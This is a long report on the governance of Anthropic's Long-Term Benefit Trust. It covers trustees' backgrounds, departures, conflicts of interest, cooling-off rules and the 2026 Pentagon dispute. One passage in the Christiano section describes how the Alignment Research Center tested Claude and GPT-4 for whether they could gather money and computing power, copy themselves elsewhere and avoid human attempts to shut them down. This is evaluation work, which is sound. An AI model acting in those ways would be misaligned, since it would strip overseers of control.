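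*Anthropic is not being consistently candid* called these statements dishonest and listed the company's ties to the movement, including those of the three trustees at the time. A commenter pointed to Amodei and Karnofsky's 2017 wedding website, which described both as excited about effective altruism. Others thought quoting a wedding page was unfair. An Anthropic employee who identifies with the movement wrote that the Wired quotes alone gave "a pretty misleading picture". The employee considered Anthropic far closer to the movement than almost any other large company, but far less close than the movement's own organizations.

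Amodei may have described her current views accurately, since people do leave movements. The company also had practical reasons to distance itself from effective altruism. FTX's collapse had damaged the movement's reputation, and many people in the technology industry blamed effective altruists for the attempt to remove Sam Altman at OpenAI. Even the head of Coefficient Giving said in September 2026 that the label "definitely has a lot of baggage," in Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

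To judge the trustees' independence, outsiders need to know about their past employers, funders and friendships, whether or not anyone involved still uses the term "effective altruism". Outsiders learned much of this from forum users and journalists.

### Why Robinson and Bahl left

On January 21, 2026, Anthropic announced that Robinson and Bahl had "concluded their terms as Trustees." It gave no further reason.

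The wording suggests that their terms ran out. But if their one-year terms began with the September 2023 announcement, they would have been about four months into a new term in January. Their terms may have started on a different date, or they may have agreed to stay until Cuéllar was ready to join.

When they left, Bahl said she had been impressed by how seriously Anthropic's leaders took safety, and Robinson said their commitment had lasted as the company grew. Shah credited both departing trustees with helping to build the Trust from the ground up. These statements are weak evidence, because a company rarely publishes a departing overseer's complaints in its own announcement. Still, neither trustee appears to have criticized Anthropic since.

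Their departure ended the movement's majority on the Trust, if a former GiveWell manager, a GiveWell grantee and the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism all count as part of the movement. It came while Anthropic was distancing itself from the movement and about ten months before its stock market listing, so the company may have welcomed the change. But more than two years is also a normal time to spend in a part-time role alongside a demanding job. No public evidence shows that anyone pushed them out.

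### Shared concern or a closed circle

A body meant to guard against AI catastrophes needs members who think such catastrophes are possible. Someone who saw AI as ordinary software would see a delayed release mainly as lost revenue. People in effective altruism had worried about dangerous AI for years before the industry was worth much, and many had given up income for their principles. Anthropic's board therefore had a good reason to look within the movement for trustees who would hold the company to its mission.

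Shah's and Bahl's backgrounds could also help them disagree with executives who are convinced that they are acting for humanity's benefit. GiveWell's researchers often have to tell sincere, hardworking charities that their programs do not work well enough to recommend, and a trustee needs the same habit. But Shah, Bahl and Robinson had not made careers in AI safety, so after Christiano left, the case for them rested more on their general judgment and values than on technical knowledge of the risks.

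The less favorable interpretation is that the company's founders, several of its first investors and the people meant to oversee it all came from one small circle. People in such a circle may share assumptions that an outsider would question. A major one, on which Anthropic depends, is that the world is safer if cautious people build the most powerful AI than if they leave it to others. A trustee whose friends and former colleagues had staked their careers on that idea might treat it as settled and focus on how carefully Anthropic builds its models rather than whether it should build them.

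Part of this circle had tried to oversee an AI company before. Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017, and Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from that year until 2021. The Amodeis worked there for much of that time and left in late 2020, partly because they thought the company was becoming too commercial. Karnofsky took AI risk seriously and was close to some of the staff most worried about it, but he did not keep OpenAI on the course they wanted. He was only one of several directors, however, while the Trust can elect a majority of Anthropic's board.

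People in this circle also disagree about Anthropic more than the unfavorable interpretation assumes. In November 2026 Moskovitz said that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing" and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people, including a former researcher who had quit over safety, protested outside Anthropic's headquarters. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Nolan that Anthropic "is absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community." The company replied that it was still putting safety first, in line with its vision, and wanted to make AI companies compete on safety. A trustee with friends in these circles would hear from harsh critics of the company as well as its defenders.

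People who are equally afraid of AI now disagree about whether Anthropic reduces the danger or adds to it. This also weakens the favorable case, because one cannot predict from a trustee's concern about AI risk what that trustee would do about a new model. The founding trustees' ties to effective altruism probably made them more willing to resist investors who wanted faster profits, but probably also made it harder for them to oppose Anthropic's founders, whose judgment many of their friends and funders had trusted for years.

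### What the trustees' decisions reveal

Robinson, Bahl and Shah made three publicly known appointments together: two technology executives, Kreps and Hastings, to Anthropic's board, and Fontaine to the Trust. None of these appointees came from effective altruist organizations. The trustees could have chosen prominent effective altruists, so these choices are fairly good evidence that they were not trying to bring the company under the movement's control.

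The appointments of Kreps and Hastings are much weaker evidence that the trustees were willing to oppose Anthropic's leaders. An executive preparing a company for rapid growth would probably have been happy with both, and trustees who wanted experienced directors capable of standing up to management might also have picked them. To tell the difference, outsiders would need to know which candidates the trustees rejected and whether the company objected to any of them.

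A decision the company disliked would reveal more, but none has become public. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 post from the blog AI Lab Watch, complained that Anthropic had never shown that the Trust could do anything its stockholders opposed. The Trust has since gained the right to elect a majority of the board, which answers part of that complaint. But Robinson and Bahl had left by the time Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust made up a majority. The directors chosen while they were trustees were a minority of the board, so the two trustees' record reveals little about how they would have used a majority against people they knew.

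## Resignations over other work: Matheny, Christiano and Cuéllar

The only reason Anthropic gave for Robinson's and Bahl's departures was that their terms had ended. The other three former trustees left because of other jobs. Jason Matheny ran a research institute that advised the US government on AI policy, Paul Christiano left to test AI models for the government, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to work for Anthropic.

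Resigning ends a trustee's conflict of interest but does not undo decisions the trustee has already made. Judging these cases therefore requires knowing when each conflict began as well as when the trustee left.

### Jason Matheny and RAND

Matheny had led the RAND Corporation for more than a year when Anthropic introduced him as a trustee in September 2023. RAND does much of its research for the US government, especially defense and security agencies. Matheny had also worked on technology and national security in President Biden's White House and earlier run an agency that funds research for the US intelligence services.

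Matheny's two posts could conflict because RAND advised the government on rules for AI companies while he, its chief executive, helped oversee one of them. RAND's researchers might have gone easy on Anthropic, or their clients might have suspected that they did. Matheny might also have hesitated to support a decision at Anthropic that would anger the agencies paying for RAND's work.

This potential conflict existed from his first day as a trustee, and Anthropic's board knew about his job when it chose him. It became more concrete soon after, on October 30, 2023, when Biden signed an executive order on AI that required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training, security and safety test results.

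That December, Politico reported that RAND had played a key role in drafting the order, including the reporting requirements. Politico had obtained a recording of a RAND staff meeting, held five days before the signing, in which Matheny said that RAND's analyses for security agencies had informed the order. Politico also noted that Open Philanthropy, which had given RAND millions of dollars that year, favored similar requirements.

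RAND did not deny taking part. Its spokesman replied that the institute exists to study important issues and share its research and expertise with policymakers. That is a good defense of RAND advising the White House, but a weaker defense of its chief executive having held a position at a company that the order would cover.

No public evidence shows that Matheny shaped the order to help Anthropic. The reporting requirements applied to its rivals too, and their threshold was so high that probably no existing model had reached it. Matheny also owned no Anthropic stock. Still, Anthropic could have benefited without anyone intending it, because a company that already tested its models for catastrophic risks would find such rules easier to follow than a less careful competitor would.

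Matheny left the Trust in December 2023. Anthropic later said he wanted to "preempt any potential conflicts of interest" with RAND's policy initiatives. RAND had already advised on the executive order while he was a trustee, though Anthropic's wording suggests that any conflicts were still in the future. Anthropic has not said whether he stayed out of any of the Trust's discussions that fall.

It also has not said whether the criticism of RAND hastened his departure. RAND had its own reasons to avoid the appearance of a conflict. It runs several research centers for the government, and federal contracting rules require them to be free of organizational conflicts of interest. The same month, Republican and Democratic leaders of the House science committee questioned how the government's standards agency planned to fund outside research on AI safety. Politico reported that RAND was a likely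 recipient of the funding.

Afterward Matheny stayed at RAND, which kept working on subjects that mattered to Anthropic, such as how AI companies could protect their models from theft, the topic of a long report it published in May 2024. If he had still been a trustee, he would have been leading an institute that advised governments on how well companies like Anthropic should guard their models.

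Anthropic does not appear to have announced Matheny's departure at the time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, published at the end of May 2024, first cited a magazine article as a sign that he was still a trustee, but was then corrected to say that he had left months earlier. For about half a year, even people who followed the Trust closely could believe that it had a national security expert when it did not.

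### Paul Christiano and the AI Safety Institute

Christiano's work outside the Trust created two conflicts. The first came from the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit he had founded and still led when he became a trustee, and the second from the government job he left the Trust to take.

The center had a team that tested AI models for dangerous abilities. In early 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to their models, Claude and GPT-4. The team examined whether the models could get money and computing power, copy themselves to other computers and avoid human attempts to shut them down. It concluded that they could not yet do these things.

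An organization that Christiano led had therefore tested Anthropic's technology before the company announced him as a trustee. The testing team split from the center in December 2023 to become METR, a separate nonprofit. In his official biography, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2024) credits Christiano with launching this testing.

For at least three months, Christiano was both a trustee and the head of an organization that tested AI companies' models. If the trustees had wanted to know how reliable an outside test of Claude was, he might have had to judge his own staff's work. He would also have had a reason to want Anthropic to keep giving his staff access.

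But both roles required him to find out whether Anthropic's models were dangerous, and he had no stock that would lose value if they were. Someone else managed the testing team day to day. His experience was also one of the best reasons to have him on the Trust, since few people at the time knew how to test a model for these abilities.

The second conflict arose when the government recruited Christiano. In April 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named him head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a new office within NIST, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The institute studied the risks of advanced AI and developed tests for them, but it could not order a company to do anything. Christiano's job was to design and run tests of leading companies' models. NIST added that he would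 advise on reducing the risks those tests found.

In early March, VentureBeat reported that some NIST employees had threatened to resign over the choice of Christiano. Its anonymous sources said these employees feared that his ties to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity. They also complained that leaders had rushed the hiring. No wave of resignations became public, and it is unclear from the anonymous accounts how many people shared the objection.

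Christiano told a journalist by email that he had resigned from the Trust before starting the government job, according to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Anthropic says he left in April. If NIST employees expected his appointment by early March, as VentureBeat reported, he was probably discussing the job for at least a month while he was still a trustee. That would have been a conflict, because at the time he had access to information about a company whose models he would soon be testing for the government.

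Leaving the Trust kept Christiano from holding both posts at once, but it did not settle how he should treat Anthropic in his new job. On August 29, 2024, the institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. In November it published the results of tests it had run with its British counterpart on a new version of Claude.

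Under federal ethics rules, government employees should generally stay out of a matter involving an organization they served in the past year, including as a trustee, if a reasonable person would question their impartiality. A lawyer could argue that Christiano had served the Trust and not Anthropic, but under the rules employees should also consider other relationships that would raise the same doubt. The agreement and the tests both came within a year of his resignation.

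An agency can let an employee take part anyway if the government's need for that person outweighs the concern. NIST would have had a strong case for doing so, because Anthropic was one of only two companies with such an agreement, and a head of AI safety who could not work on its models would have missed much of the institute's most important testing.

Neither NIST nor the Commerce Department appears to have said whether Christiano recused himself or received permission. Agencies rarely publish such decisions for employees at his level, so the silence here does not suggest that anyone broke the rules. The Trust's ban on owning Anthropic stock probably made his move simpler, because federal criminal law bars government employees from working on matters affecting companies in which they own a significant stake.

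### Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar before the Trust

Cuéllar had the broadest government experience of any trustee so far. He served on California's Supreme Court, where he wrote opinions on subjects including technology and privacy. He had also worked in three presidential administrations and taught law at Stanford. When he joined the Trust in January 2026, he was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and chaired the board of the Hewlett Foundation, a large charitable funder. Shah told Anthropic that the trustees needed people who understood AI's effect on competition between countries.

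Cuéllar had also helped shape a law that applies to Anthropic. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required AI developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm, then asked a group of experts to propose a better approach. Cuéllar led the group with Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley.

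The group's final report, published in June 2025, recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders examine those practices, and that the state protect whistleblowers and collect incident reports. Dastin writes in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* that the report informed SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. The law protects whistleblowers at AI companies and requires high-revenue developers to report on their safety standards and on incidents. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* describes SB 53 as the first US law focused specifically on AI safety.

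Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it. The company said it would prefer a federal law but did not want to wait for one. It also praised the bill for following the expert group's approach, which relied more on disclosure than on detailed technical rules. Anthropic already published much of what the law would require, so complying would take relatively little extra work.

None of this shows that Cuéllar had a conflict of interest when he wrote the report. He finished it about seven months before joining the Trust, and the legislature, not his group, wrote the law. People with no connection to Anthropic supported the same measures.

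He and the company agreed on enough that each might have welcomed the other. Anthropic's leaders knew from a public document that he favored rules they could accept. If the trustees took as long to find him as Anthropic's board took to find the first five, their search began while his group was still at work. But nobody has said when the trustees first approached him, and a shorter search would not have overlapped with the group's work.

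### From trustee to executive

On August 4, 2026, Anthropic named Cuéllar its first chief global affairs officer, to lead its policy work and its relations with governments around the world. Dastin reported that he would answer to Daniela Amodei, the company's president. For the previous six and a half months, he had been one of the trustees responsible for choosing most of the directors who oversee her and the other executives.

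Anthropic clearly needed someone like him. The Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain risk in March, after it refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and Anthropic sued. The Trump administration later restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, then lifted the restrictions after about three weeks when the company made security commitments, according to The Next Web. A company spokesperson told Dastin that Anthropic had wanted a consensus builder with experience in government and AI.

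Cuéllar was a trustee during these disputes. Trustees advise Anthropic on major decisions, and he knew more about the federal government than most people the company could have asked. He and Anthropic's executives may have found they worked well together. That could innocently explain the job offer, but overseers can also become close to the people they oversee in this way.

The announcement did not include a date for the first conversation about the job. In January, Anthropic had said Cuéllar would leave Carnegie in July and return to Stanford to lead a research center and a graduate scholarship program. He left Carnegie in July, but by early August he was joining Anthropic, so his plans must have changed between January and early August.

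The timing matters because the Trust made several important choices during those months. Anthropic announced two new directors, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. The trustees elected Ben Bernanke as a trustee and left Jay Kreps's board seat empty after he resigned in May. The company was also preparing to go public, and Kahn reported that it confidentially filed a draft of its plans with regulators in June.

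If Anthropic first raised the job in late July, the talks could have affected few of these choices. But if it did so in the spring, Cuéllar may have voted on directors and on a fellow trustee while hoping to work for Daniela Amodei. The Trust had only three trustees until Bernanke arrived, so Cuéllar's vote could have decided a disagreement. Companies usually need at least a few weeks to recruit an executive at this level, so it seems likely that the talks began while he was a trustee. He may have stayed out of the Trust's business during the talks, but neither he nor Anthropic has said so.

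No public evidence suggests that he cast a vote to please his future employer. Trustees with no interest in a job could reasonably have picked the same directors. But outsiders cannot rule out that the prospect of a job influenced him, and the company could clear up much of the doubt by disclosing when talks began.

The public reaction was mostly warm. Oren Cass, a friend of Cuéllar's who founded a conservative think tank, told Dastin that Cuéllar would be open-minded toward the Trump administration's positions. Tani Cantil-Sakauye, California's former chief justice, praised him as a problem solver and peacemaker in the Daily Journal's *Former Justice Cuellar joins Anthropic as global affairs chief*. Both had known him for years, and neither addressed whether a trustee should go straight to a senior job at the company.

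News coverage also focused on Anthropic's problems in Washington. Dastin and The Next Web both mentioned that Cuéllar was leaving the Trust, but only as background to the appointment. In its announcement, Anthropic quoted Cuéllar and Daniela Amodei but none of the remaining trustees, and promised only that the Trust would choose a successor in its normal way.

### Conflicts before and after leaving

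The table separates the time when each person may have had a conflict as a trustee from what happened afterward.

| Trustee | Source of the conflict | Possible conflict while a trustee | After leaving the Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matheny | RAND's advice on AI policy | From his first day until he left in December 2023 | Ended |
| Christiano | His center's testing of AI models | Until the testing team separated in December 2023 | Had already ended |
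| Christiano | Government job testing AI models | Probably from March 2024 or earlier until April | Continued in a new form at the AI Safety Institute |
| Cuéllar | Job at Anthropic | From an unknown date until he left in August 2026 | Ended for the Trust, since he became an executive |

Matheny's resignation largely resolved the conflict between his two roles, because he kept his older job and gave up his seat on the Trust, leaving him no further say over Anthropic. Christiano's resignation protected the Trust but left the government to manage his past connection with the company. Cuéllar's resignation could not undo any influence the other job had already had on his decisions as a trustee.

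Those decisions also mattered more than his predecessors'. When Matheny and Christiano left, the trustees had not yet publicly appointed anyone to Anthropic's board. The two men's votes could have affected the early search for a director and the trustees' advice to the company, but not who controlled the board. While Cuéllar was a trustee, directors whom the Trust had chosen became a majority of the board.

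### How the hope of a job can affect oversight

A trustee can have a conflict of interest without a written job offer. A trustee who thinks Anthropic might one day be a good place to work has a reason to avoid annoying its executives, and may do so without noticing. This is harder to detect than a financial stake in the company. Anthropic describes its trustees as "financially disinterested" in its 2026 registration statement, but a trustee could fit that description while discussing a job that comes with a large salary and stock.

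Research on other professions shows that this effect can occur. The finance scholars Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia studied credit rating analysts who later went to work for companies they had rated. Before changing jobs, the analysts rated their future employers more favorably than other agencies did.

The prospect of another job can also make people stricter. Ed deHaan and colleagues studied lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined law firms that defend companies against it. On average, these lawyers had enforced the law more aggressively than those who stayed. One explanation is that law firms want to hire lawyers who have proved their skill in difficult cases.

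Cuéllar's situation looks more like that of the credit analysts, because the company that hired him was the one he had overseen. A lawyer can impress a future employer by being tough on someone else, whereas a trustee who wanted a job at Anthropic would have to be tough on Anthropic itself. Anthropic's leaders might admire that, especially if they sincerely wanted good oversight, but a trustee could not count on it.

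The hire may also affect trustees who never discuss a job with Anthropic, because they now know that the company is willing to recruit senior staff from the Trust. Bernanke, who is in his seventies and has already run the Federal Reserve, is unlikely to be looking for such a post, but younger trustees, now or in the future, might think about it more.

### Job talks under government ethics rules

A US criminal law bars federal employees from taking part in a matter that would affect the finances of an organization with which they are negotiating for a job. Violations can lead to prison. Ethics regulations apply even before negotiations start. An employee who sends a company a résumé, or responds with anything other than a refusal when the company suggests a job, must stay out of matters that would affect the company. Replying that it would be better to talk in a few months does not count as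 a refusal.

Senior officials must also notify their ethics office within three business days of starting negotiations. The agency then has a record of when the negotiations began and a chance to reassign work. Under a similar rule, Cuéllar would have told Shah or another trustee about the first serious conversation, stopped voting, and stopped receiving sensitive information about the company.

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the AI Safety Institute, later made a comparable move. She left the government in February 2025 and joined Anthropic that year. She had led the institute when it signed its agreement with the company. Nothing public suggests that she discussed a job with Anthropic while in office. If she had, federal rules would have required her to withdraw from matters involving the company, a requirement that did not apply to private trustees.

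Stepping aside does little to restrain an official who hopes for a job but has not yet talked to anyone about it. Some agencies therefore require a cooling-off period, a set time that must pass before a former official may take certain work. Many of these rules only stop former officials from lobbying their old colleagues, but the rule for bank examiners is stricter. Anyone who served as a bank's senior examiner for at least two months of their final year in government may not work for that bank for a year after leaving.

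The rule for senior bank examiners is the closest match to Cuéllar's case, because an examiner also sees a company's confidential information and judges its managers. Cuéllar had been a trustee for more than six months. If he had been a senior examiner joining the bank he examined, he would have had to wait until August 2027.

### Auditors and company directors

Accounting firms check the financial statements of public companies, and investors need them to do it honestly. The energy company Enron had hired many people from its audit firm before it collapsed in 2001. Congress responded the next year by requiring a cooling-off period. A firm may not audit a company if the company's chief executive or a top financial officer worked on the company's audit as an employee of that firm during the year before the new audit began.

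The penalty falls on the accounting firm, which loses a client and so has a reason to watch where its employees go. The profession's ethics code also requires an auditor who is considering a job with a client to report it and leave the audit team. The cooling-off rule would not fit the Trust exactly, because Cuéllar's new job does not involve preparing financial statements and Anthropic cannot simply replace the Trust when a trustee joins the company.

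A Nasdaq stock exchange rule applies in the other direction. A director does not count as independent if, in the past three years, the company has employed them or paid them more than $120,000 in any 12-month period, apart from board fees and a few other kinds of payment.

This look-back test would not have prevented Cuéllar's move. An independent director can take an executive job without a waiting period, but then no longer counts as independent. The test would matter if he left Anthropic and wanted to return to an oversight role, because a director in that position would have to wait three years to qualify as independent again.

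### Whether any such rule binds trustees

No known cooling-off rule applies to Anthropic's trustees. The federal rules cover government employees, the auditing rules cover accountants and their firms, and Nasdaq's test covers directors. Trustees belong to none of these groups. Anthropic was still a private company when Cuéllar left, so Nasdaq's rules did not apply even to its directors.

The Trust agreement could contain its own restriction. The public could not check this when any of the three men left, because Anthropic first published the agreement in October 2026, in the exhibits Rijo described.

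Cuéllar's move is good evidence that no effective one-year ban was in force. Anthropic said in one announcement that he had stepped down from the Trust and would join the company. If the agreement contained a waiting period, it was very short, did not cover this job, or was waived. A duty to disclose job talks or to stop voting would be harder to detect from outside, because trustees could follow it without telling the public.

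Anthropic decides whom it hires, so it could create a cooling-off period without changing the Trust agreement. It could promise not to employ or pay a former trustee for a year, apart from any money still due for past service. This would make it harder for a trustee to gain from pleasing management, even before anyone mentioned a job.

But such a promise might discourage good candidates. Trustees serve part-time for one-year terms, and few people understand both AI and government. Some of them might not want to give up the chance to work at one of the world's most important AI companies for a temporary role. Anthropic might also lose the help of someone it badly needed in a crisis with the government.

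Waiting would probably have done Cuéllar little harm, though, because he had planned to return to Stanford and still held a professorship there. Anthropic could have hired another experienced diplomat or former official in the meantime, and the Trust would have kept a trustee who had served for less than seven months.

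## Later appointments from security, economics and science

Four trustees have been elected since 2023. One of them, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left for a job at Anthropic. The other three are Richard Fontaine, who runs a security think tank; the economist Ben Bernanke; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. In early December 2026, they and the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, made up the whole Trust. None of the three came from an effective altruist organization. Their outside ties are mostly to defense, finance and a university that uses Anthropic's products.

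### Richard Fontaine

Fontaine is chief executive of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a bipartisan think tank in Washington. He previously worked at the State Department and the National Security Council and advised Senator John McCain on foreign policy. He also spent four years on the Defense Policy Board, whose outside experts advise the secretary of defense. In April 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the members of the Pentagon's advisory boards, so Fontaine's service had probably ended before he became a trustee that June. Anthropic mentioned no other current government role when it announced his appointment.

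Shah said the Trust needed Fontaine's experience because increasingly powerful AI would affect global security. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he had long believed that democracies must keep the lead in responsible AI development, and that Fontaine would help the Trust guide the company through decisions affecting the global balance of power. Many people at CNAS share that outlook. Its researchers have argued for tighter controls on exports of advanced chips to China, a policy Anthropic also supports.

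Fontaine's statement includes a rare detail about how trustees join. He said his conversations with Dario Amodei, company president Daniela Amodei, and the Trust had made clear to him that Anthropic took the challenges of AI seriously, so both executives had spoken with him before the announcement. They may have been assessing him as a candidate or only answering his questions, but the consultation with Anthropic evidently involved more than sending its leaders a name.

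### Who pays for CNAS

As chief executive, Fontaine must keep CNAS funded, and some of its money has come from the same source that supported the founding trustees' employers. In July 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended a three-year grant of $5.1 million for CNAS's work on AI policy, according to Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security*. Good Ventures is the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who had invested in Anthropic in 2021. Open Philanthropy later recommended another $8.3 million over three years for similar work.

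The two grants total about $13.5 million. If the second began when the first ran out, it has covered most of Fontaine's time as a trustee. He is not part of the effective altruism movement, and nothing public suggests that the grants affected his election. But three trustees with their own links to these funders elected him. Even after two of them left, two of the four trustees serving in late 2026 led organizations that this network of donors had supported.

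CNAS also takes money from the defense industry and the government. In its 2020 fiscal year, the military contractor Northrop Grumman and the US State Department each gave at least $500,000, according to *Center for a New American Security*, a profile on InfluenceWatch, a website run by the conservative Capital Research Center. The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors a more restrained US foreign policy, counted more than $6 million in gifts to CNAS from Pentagon contractors over about five years.

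The Financial Times reported in 2022 that large technology companies had nearly doubled their donations to four Washington think tanks, including CNAS, to at least $1.2 million in 2019–20. Anthropic did not exist in those years, but Google and Amazon have since invested heavily in it, so a gift from either to CNAS would give Fontaine another indirect tie to Anthropic's investors.

CNAS has rules meant to keep donors from influencing its research. CNAS says it sends every donor a letter stating that it keeps full control of the work. It does not lobby or take positions as an institution, and it publishes a list of its donors every year. But it also tells companies that corporate partners can "shape strategic policy conversations" and gain access to its experts. The rules are less effective at keeping a chief executive from wanting to please a donor than at protecting what researchers write.

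### The same conflict that Matheny left over

Jason Matheny left the Trust in 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Fontaine's position at CNAS is much the same. In November 2025, five months after he became a trustee, CNAS published *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), a report on how the federal government should manage the risks of advanced AI.

The paper recommended giving the government's AI testing center more money and having it lead federal work on AI risks. It also called for stronger protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. In case voluntary cooperation failed, it recommended that officials plan how to require developers to share information and test their models for dangerous capabilities. These measures would affect Anthropic and its competitors.

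Egan and colleagues thanked the report's funder, Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away. The opening pages also include author biographies and CNAS's statement on its independence, but do not mention that CNAS's chief executive is an Anthropic trustee. A congressional aide could have read those pages without learning of the connection, which one sentence would have disclosed.

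Differences between RAND and CNAS may explain why Matheny left and Fontaine has stayed. RAND had to follow federal conflict-of-interest rules and had helped with an executive order that covered Anthropic, while CNAS publishes recommendations that officials can ignore. But the basic problem is the same, because Fontaine's staff advise the government on rules for a company he helps oversee. He has now been a trustee for about six times as long as Matheny was, and neither Anthropic nor CNAS appears to have explained how he handles this conflict.

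### The dispute with the Pentagon

A trustee with a security background should be most useful in a crisis like Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Defense Department. The department wanted a contract allowing it to use Claude for "all lawful purposes." Rosen (2026), a technology policy researcher at Oxford, explained that Dario Amodei insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance within the United States and for fully autonomous weapons.

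On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth said he was also labeling the company a supply-chain risk, which could keep military contractors from working with it (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic technology*). The formal notice followed on March 4. The government usually uses this label for companies it suspects of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

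Anthropic challenged the label in two court cases. On April 8 a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend it during the litigation. According to Tech Policy Press, the judges accepted that the label could harm the company, but they did not want to make the military keep using an unwanted supplier during a war. Anthropic lost its challenge in September. The next month, 17 former officials from both parties asked the court to reconsider and warned that its decision threatened all defense contractors, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*.

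Shah, Fontaine and Cuéllar were the trustees when the dispute broke out. They were supposed to advise Anthropic on major decisions, and the dispute involved one. Neither Fontaine nor the Trust appears to have commented publicly on it, and Anthropic has not disclosed whether it asked the trustees for advice.

One of Fontaine's senior colleagues, CNAS executive vice president Paul Scharre, did comment. He called the label contradictory because the military had used Anthropic's tools in its operations in Iran, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Defense Department*. Scharre is a well-known expert on autonomous weapons and had good reason to give his own view. CNAS takes no institutional positions, so his remark is not evidence of what Fontaine thought.

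Fontaine's position at CNAS gave him reasons both for and against wanting a quick settlement. Its donors included government agencies and defense contractors that might have to stop using Claude in their military work, so a trustee worried about fundraising might have wanted Anthropic to settle quickly. But the Pentagon also limited its ties with CNAS in 2026. InfluenceWatch describes a department memo that barred service members from attending certain programs and fellowships at a group of institutions from September. Fontaine might therefore have had less to lose by opposing Hegseth than a year earlier.

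His experience does not show which side he would have taken either. Someone who has worked on defense policy could think that Anthropic was right to refuse because AI models are too unreliable to choose targets without human approval, but could also think that an elected government should decide how the military uses lawful tools. The trustees may also have disagreed with one another.

Even a full account of the trustees' advice would have been a limited test of their independence. Anthropic designed the Trust partly for cases in which the company might put revenue ahead of safety. In this case its chief executive gave up revenue to keep limits on the use of Claude, so trustees who agreed with him had no decision to block. A better test would be a profitable decision they thought was dangerous. Anthropic could still disclose useful details about the Pentagon dispute, such as whether the board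 consulted the trustees and whether Fontaine stayed out because of CNAS's donors.

### Ben Bernanke

Bernanke was the most famous person to join the Trust. He chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014 and led its response to the 2008 financial crisis. Before that, he spent more than two decades as an academic economist, mostly at Princeton. He shared the 2022 Nobel Prize in economics for his research on the Great Depression, which showed how bank failures can make a downturn much worse.

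When Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment in July 2026, Daniela Amodei and Shah stressed different parts of a trustee's job. Amodei said his judgment would make the company better at anticipating how AI affects workers and economies. Shah praised his independence at the Fed and called it the standard the trustees look for. Bernanke will advise Anthropic on its economic research, but he may also have to decide, as an overseer, whether the company is being honest about the findings, for example if they point to large job losses.

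Bernanke has done similar work before, when the Bank of England asked him to review its economic forecasting after it failed to foresee how high inflation would rise. In his 2024 report, he wrote that some of the bank's key software was badly out of date, and he recommended dropping the charts it had used for decades to show uncertainty in its forecasts. He was willing to criticize an institution that had asked for his review, but that review was meant to be public, whereas what a trustee tells Anthropic normally stays private.

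Bernanke is also a distinguished fellow at the Brookings Institution. Brookings, another of the four think tanks in the Financial Times analysis, has taken money from technology companies too. This matters less for Bernanke's independence than CNAS's funding does for Fontaine's, because Bernanke does not run Brookings and has other sources of income.

Bernanke's work for financial firms could matter more. In 2015, the year after he left the Fed, he became a senior adviser to the hedge fund Citadel and the bond manager PIMCO. He told The New York Times he knew that people worried about officials taking jobs in finance. He turned down banks and chose Citadel partly because the Fed did not regulate it, and he said he would not lobby.

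Anthropic did not mention either firm when it appointed him. It is unclear whether Bernanke still advised them in 2026 or had other paid work in finance. If he did, Anthropic's stock market listing would make the connection more sensitive, because trustees can learn about safety problems and board changes before the public does, and investment firms could profit from that information. Insider trading law would forbid Bernanke to pass it on, and there is no sign that he has. A public list of each trustee's paid positions would let investors check for such connections.

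Anthropic also gained from Bernanke's reputation. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*, called him a "rare institutional heavyweight" for a structure that critics still question, and thought the signal was deliberate. The company appointed him about a month after it confidentially filed its plans for the listing. Investors who had never heard of the Trust would recognize his name. The company would have liked the choice even if he turned out to be a passive trustee, though that does not make him any less independent.

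### Christopher Stubbs

Stubbs was on one of the teams that discovered in the 1990s that the universe is expanding faster and faster. He later became the first project scientist for what is now the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, and he was Harvard's dean of science from 2018 to 2024. Kahn reported that Anthropic noted Stubbs had written about how using AI in research can make results hard for other scientists to reproduce, because a model may give different answers to the same question.

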